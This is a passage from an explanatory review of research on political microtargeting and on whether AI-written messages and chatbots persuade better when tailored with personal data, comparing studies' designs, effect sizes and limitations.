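The word "potential" in the title of Tappin and colleagues' paper reflects the gap between a survey and a campaign. A campaign has to guess many voters' traits, get the right ad to the right person and hope they watch it. Rand also said, as Hersh had, that campaigns, unlike companies selling products, rarely find out whether their persuasion worked.

The experiment also measured opinions of policies rather than choices between candidates. In the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman analysed, campaigns could change votes on ballot measures but had almost no effect in general elections. If the best single ad has no effect on support for a presidential candidate, targeting that is 70% more effective would have no effect either. However, the researchers had a limited set of videos, and a campaign with more varied ones might find larger differences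 between groups.

Both sides of the argument over microtargeting can therefore cite the paper. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) lists it among studies showing that targeted ads are more effective, and gives the advantage as "up to 70%", although 70% was the average. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, go further and describe the persuasive benefits of microtargeting in general as "well-established". But *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) says existing research suggests that microtargeted messages rarely beat the most persuasive single message. Researchers have since applied the same comparison to messages written by AI.

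Choosing ads by a voter's traits can work better than a strong alternative, as optimists about microtargeting claim. But a voter's party is often public or easy to guess, and if party accounts for nearly all of the advantage, a campaign has little reason to buy thousands of data points on each voter. The result is much stronger evidence for ordinary targeting than for psychological profiling.

### A test during the 2020 election

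Six days before the 2020 presidential election, Jacobs-Harukawa tested targeting with five real Trump campaign ads that attacked Joe Biden. The first participants saw one of the ads at random. Jacobs-Harukawa used their answers to train a model based on nine traits, including age, income, party and ideology. Later participants saw whichever ad the model predicted would leave them with the lowest opinion of Biden. After exclusions for failed attention checks and similar problems, the random group had 1,416 people and the targeted group had 845.

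Targeting had no significant effect on the whole sample, or on Democrats or Republicans. But among 586 unaligned people who had not yet voted, it raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 points and lowered the share who planned to vote for him by 7.1 points.

These effects are very large for a short ad and may be overstated. Jacobs-Harukawa examined three outcomes in each of three party groups, and only these two of the nine results were statistically significant. The two are also closely related, since someone who comes to dislike Biden is less likely to plan to vote for him. The result for vote intention weakened under a different statistical model (*p* = 0.08). When the analysis included unaligned people who had already voted, the effect on dislike fell to 5.4 points.

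The two groups also took the survey one after the other, so the comparison was not fully randomised. The switch took less than an hour, and checks found no clear differences between the groups. The sample was also very young. According to the *Supplementary Information to Does Micro-targeting Work?*, about 77% of participants were under 40 and fewer than 2% were 65 or older.

The study also compared targeted ads with random ones, which makes it hard to tell how much targeting would improve on showing everyone the best single ad. Jacobs-Harukawa attributed 98% of the effect among these unaligned voters to better matching, and almost none of it to showing the stronger ads more often, but that figure does not measure targeting's advantage over the best single ad. In the invented example at the start of this section, random and matched delivery both show each ad to half the audience, so this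 method would attribute the whole 1-point gain to matching, even though showing everyone the wages ad would have produced half of it. Jacobs-Harukawa did pick ads that seemed unlikely to outperform all the others, which would reduce the best single ad's advantage over a random one, but did not test showing everyone the best ad as a separate strategy.

Jacobs-Harukawa calculated that a 7.1-point fall among unaligned voters would have reversed Biden's win in Arizona, where his margin was 0.3 points and 35.1% of voters were registered as unaligned. The calculation holds only if the effect lasts until people vote and a campaign can reproduce it among voters who are older and less attentive than the participants.

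### What campaigns gain from testing alone

A campaign can find its best single message without knowing anything about individual voters. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues measured the potential gain in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024). They analysed 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had run through a company called Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the company's complete archive, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

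| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation between ads (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The standard deviations estimate how much the ads' effects differed, after allowing for chance. They are small in absolute terms, consistent with Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's findings, but large relative to the average effects. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of five ads will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical one. For a presidential campaign in 2020, the best ad would have an effect of about 1.15 points instead of 0.8, a gain of more than 40%. In the 2018 races, the gain would have been about 75%. Campaigns that test ads will sometimes pick the wrong one, so their gain would be somewhat smaller. Hewitt and colleagues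 also expected all these effects to be much smaller outside surveys.

Campaigns have to run the tests because theory is a poor substitute. The researchers coded the ads for tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other features, and found that none reliably predicted which ads would persuade. Features that seemed to help in 2018 failed to do so in 2020. Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, found mixed results across issues for messages reworded to fit different groups' moral values. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* describes research by David Broockman and colleagues in which political practitioners were no better than the public at predicting which messages would persuade. Broockman argues that campaigns put too much effort into personalising ads and too little into testing them.

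In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, the best strategy was to spend more than 10% of the media budget on experiments. Testing most benefits campaigns that can afford to show the best-performing ad to millions of people, so it tends to widen the better-funded side's advantage, even if neither side has personal data.

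## What the earlier findings led researchers to expect of AI

Writing a separate ad for every kind of voter used to take too much work to be practical. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rewrite an ad in seconds at almost no cost. Whether that matters for elections depends on what had limited microtargeting before, and earlier research suggested several possible limits.

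Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, thought the obstacle was cost. They believed the evidence now favoured microtargeting, and they described a possible "manipulation machine" in which one program infers people's personalities from what they read online and another rewrites each ad to suit them. But the experiment by Tappin and colleagues, in which targeting by one trait had worked as well as targeting by several, suggested that a campaign that could already afford separate ads for Democrats and Republicans would gain little from a thousand more versions. Better writing would also not fix the lack of feedback that Rand had described.

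### Ads rewritten for a personality

Simchon and colleagues began with ten real political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain. They used a language model to score how strongly each ad's text should appeal to people high in openness. Participants then rated how persuasive the ads were, from 1 to 5, and answered a questionnaire about their own openness. For each person and ad, the researchers calculated

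mismatch = |*z*(person's openness) − *z*(ad's openness)|

where *z* puts both scores on a common scale measured in standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points in the first study, which had 440 participants, and by 0.08 in a repeat with 804.

Next, they had two LLMs, GPT-3 and the more capable ChatGPT, write a high-openness and a low-openness version of each ad. In a vaccine example from the group's slides (Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues, *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*), the version for open people invited them to "experience the extraordinary", while the other urged readers to "take the traditional approach". With the GPT-3 ads, a standard deviation of mismatch led to a drop of only 0.01 points, which was not statistically significant. With the ChatGPT ads, the drop was 0.03 points, which was significant but less than half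 the drop for the original ads.

Simchon and colleagues acknowledged that these effects are small but argued that they matter at scale. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. But they counted someone as persuaded if that person's rating of the ad crossed the midpoint of the scale. Participants never reported their opinions on the issues before and after seeing the ads, and the study had no neutral AI-written ad for comparison. A campaign would also have to guess each voter's openness. In the slides, guesses based on what people read had a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.19, well below the 0.3 that Kogan reported for his scores.

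In the follow-up on warnings, Carrella and colleagues recruited people from the top and bottom 30% for openness and showed them real ads that either suited their personality or did not. Across three studies with 1,767 participants, people rated the matched ads 0.15 to 0.22 points higher on the five-point scale. Half of the matched ads came with a pop-up saying the ad seemed to be written in a style tailored to appeal to the reader. The pop-up lowered ratings by at most 0.06 points, too little to matter in practice. Carrella and colleagues suggested that some people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the ad was right for them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports better results from warnings in experiments where a chatbot tried to change people's political beliefs.

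Both of these projects, like the Facebook studies, compared well-matched ads with badly matched ones. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) used a more demanding comparison, between messages that ChatGPT wrote to fit people's psychological profiles and messages it had not personalised. The personalised messages still had significantly more influence. The evidence came from seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, or about 255 each.

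### Tailored messages against generic ones

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) was the first study to apply the best-single-message comparison to AI-written text. The experiment had 8,587 participants. A web application passed each person's answers about themselves to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which immediately wrote a message for that person. Some people read a message tailored to between one and nine of their traits, others read one tailored to traits they did not have, and a third group read a generic message that GPT-4 had written without personal data. The table gives the persuasive effect of each type of message in percentage points.

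| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong traits | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.226). Based on that *P* value, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.9. An advantage of 70%, like the one Tappin and colleagues found, would have been a gain of 4.3 points. Messages written for the wrong traits had only half the effect of generic ones.

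As expected, messages tailored to one trait did about as well as messages tailored to nine. Each additional trait added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. But Tappin and colleagues had found a substantial benefit from tailoring to the first trait, and this study did not find even that benefit.

Hackenburg and Margetts offered three explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may also have represented the beliefs of particular groups poorly. Or it may have captured a group's typical view but not the variety within it, which would produce stereotyped messages that put people off. Participants were in fact 3 points more likely to attribute the tailored messages to an AI.

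Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to avoid clumsy tailoring by telling GPT-4 not to mention the reader's characteristics. They ran one experiment on immigration and another on what schools teach, with about 1,800 Americans in each. Participants read a generic message or a tailored one, or had a six-turn conversation with the model. The researchers had predicted that tailored messages would beat generic ones and that conversations would beat both. Instead, nearly every approach moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and none clearly outperformed the others.

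The experiments by Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, which is enough to rule out a very large benefit from tailoring. But if a generic message moves opinion by 2.5 points, a tailored message that is 70% more effective moves it only 1.75 points further. The experiments could therefore have missed an effect as large, in relative terms, as the one Tappin and colleagues reported.

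### What a chatbot gains from personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the study people cite most often as evidence that AI can persuade by tailoring its arguments. Each of its 900 participants had a short online debate with another person or GPT-4, and some opponents were given basic facts about the participant, such as demographic details. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterward were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

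This figure combines the effect of facing GPT-4 instead of a person with the effect of the data. The effect of tailoring alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it, which the paper originally reported as statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error and reported in *Author Correction* (2026) that personal data raised GPT-4's odds of winning someone over by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (*P* = 0.07). If GPT-4 had an even chance without the data, the data would raise that chance to about 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 69%, so tailoring may have helped a lot in these debates or not at all.

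*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cites the larger figure, 81.2%, as the gain over a persuader without personal data, but omits that this persuader was human. From this it infers a consensus that personalisation is decisive. Its own experiment cannot test whether personalisation is decisive, because every group that reads an AI's arguments receives personalised text.

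A much larger experiment gives a more precise answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs. They tried three ways of using personal data:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reasons the person had written for it, into the model's instructions.
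- They trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions, reasons and nine demographic and political facts.
- They used the same kinds of data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much each possible reply would change this person's mind, so that the chatbot could send the best one.

Together, these methods added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and none of them added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal data made the chatbots about 5% more persuasive. Other changes did much more:

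| Change | Extra persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Training the model with ten times more computing power | 1.59 |
| Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model without personal data (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a fixed message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

The reward model is relevant to Rand's point about feedback because it was trained on more than 56,000 conversations in which people had reported their opinions before and after. For the open-source models, using that feedback increased persuasion about five times as much as using personal data did, although the gain for leading commercial models was only 0.63 points. A campaign could collect similar data by paying people to talk to its chatbot and learn what changes opinions in a survey, but it still wouldn't know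 what changes votes.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compared tailored messages with. Tailoring looks most effective against a badly matched ad or a human opponent, and least effective against a good generic message from the same model. The studies also measured different outcomes. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an ad seemed, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured whether people's opinions differed from a control group's. These results can differ because someone can find an ad appealing without changing their mind about its subject.

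The type of data may explain some of the rest. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring to demographics should not work if people give their demographics little weight in their own thinking, and that tailoring to personality or moral values would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result did not show that AI tailoring is ineffective, and said that future experiments might well find an advantage.

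The 2025 *Levers* experiment weakens this objection, because a person's own reasons for a view are about as relevant as data can be, yet they added less than a point. However, the experiment did not test personality. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), researchers have more often varied a chatbot's own personality than adapted its manner to the user's personality. More unusual data might also help. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), by Wei, Qu and colleagues, people rated a chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it was secretly receiving their heart rate and pupil size. The study had only 24 participants, so its result justifies little more than a larger experiment.

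The findings of Tappin and colleagues are also a limited guide to what AI will do. Their model chose among finished ads that they had already tested, whereas GPT-4 wrote new messages for Hackenburg and Margetts without test results showing what would appeal to, say, an older religious woman. Those messages may have been poorly matched to their readers, which could explain why choosing a proven ad for each group beat the best single message but writing a new one for each person did not.

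Chatbots differ from both because they can respond to what people tell them. Even a chatbot that starts with no personal data soon learns why someone opposes a policy and can answer that objection. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing about someone before the conversation, beyond what the chatbot learns during it. Tailoring replies to what people say may explain some of the advantage of conversations over fixed messages, but the *Levers* experiment cannot show how much because the conversations also lasted longer and contained more arguments.

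### Newer experiments on tailoring

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured how people divided a ten-cent bonus between cancer charities and themselves. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, participants read six short appeals from the charities, half written by people and half by GPT-4.5. Some appeals were generic, some suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some suited a very different reader.

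Tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment. In the second, they raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for mistargeted ones. Both experiments used the same AI-written appeals, so the change was not due to the AI getting better at tailoring. Participants in the second experiment rated the tailored and generic appeals almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, and the mistargeted ones less persuasive, at 4.55.

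Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, tested a method between choosing finished ads and writing new ones. They split a message about climate policy into parts, such as its opening and its proposals for transport and housing, and asked a sample of British adults to choose between random combinations. A model trained on these choices then assembled a message for each person in a new sample. The researchers also built one broad message from the most popular parts. The broad message raised support for net-zero policies from 42% to 52% and beat the personalised messages, which did better only among people who already favoured climate action.

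Messages that the same model predicted a person would dislike reduced support more than messages it predicted they would like increased it. An opponent of climate policy could exploit this by showing each voter the proposals they like least. If the result holds for other issues, microtargeting may be more useful for attacking a policy than for promoting one. Most of the experiments on AI tailoring did not test this possibility.

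Some 2026 work is more favourable to tailoring. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that AI-written replies to harmful posts can be more persuasive when they take account of the context.

### Persuasive without tailoring

AI has meanwhile become very persuasive, but that is a separate question from whether tailoring works. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a campaign-style video arguing that unauthorised immigrants should be able to pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition. Conversations with four leading models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the video. The video lasted a minute at most, while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words, so people who talked to the AI also got a longer argument.

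Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against more skilled persuaders. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Its advantage came largely from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters. After the debaters studied how far each of their conversations had moved people, and what the AI would have written instead, they improved by 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

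Neither of these experiments varied how much the AI knew about people in advance, so they neither confirm nor refute the case for microtargeting. They do suggest one way AI could make it less necessary. One possible reason that more claims persuade better, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, is that a person who hears many arguments is more likely to come across the one that suits them. A chatbot can present dozens of arguments, whereas a campaign with room for a single slogan has to guess which one will suit its audience.

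The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later.

### Evidence from real campaigns

According to news and research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. These reports do not show that it works. There seems to be no published field experiment in which a campaign randomly sent some voters tailored AI messages and others generic ones, and then measured how they voted.

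The closest evidence comes from experiments that researchers ran during elections. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes one in which participants in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video ads do, and participants again seemed to be persuaded by relevant facts. Most of the other experiments measured policy opinions, which are easier to change than candidate preferences. However, the participants in the election experiment had still agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics.

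Simon argues that getting people's attention is the harder problem. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a campaign would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded with an LLM, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Most of the saving would disappear if voters closed the chat early. Personal data might still help campaigns find the people most willing to talk, but that would be targeting rather than tailoring.
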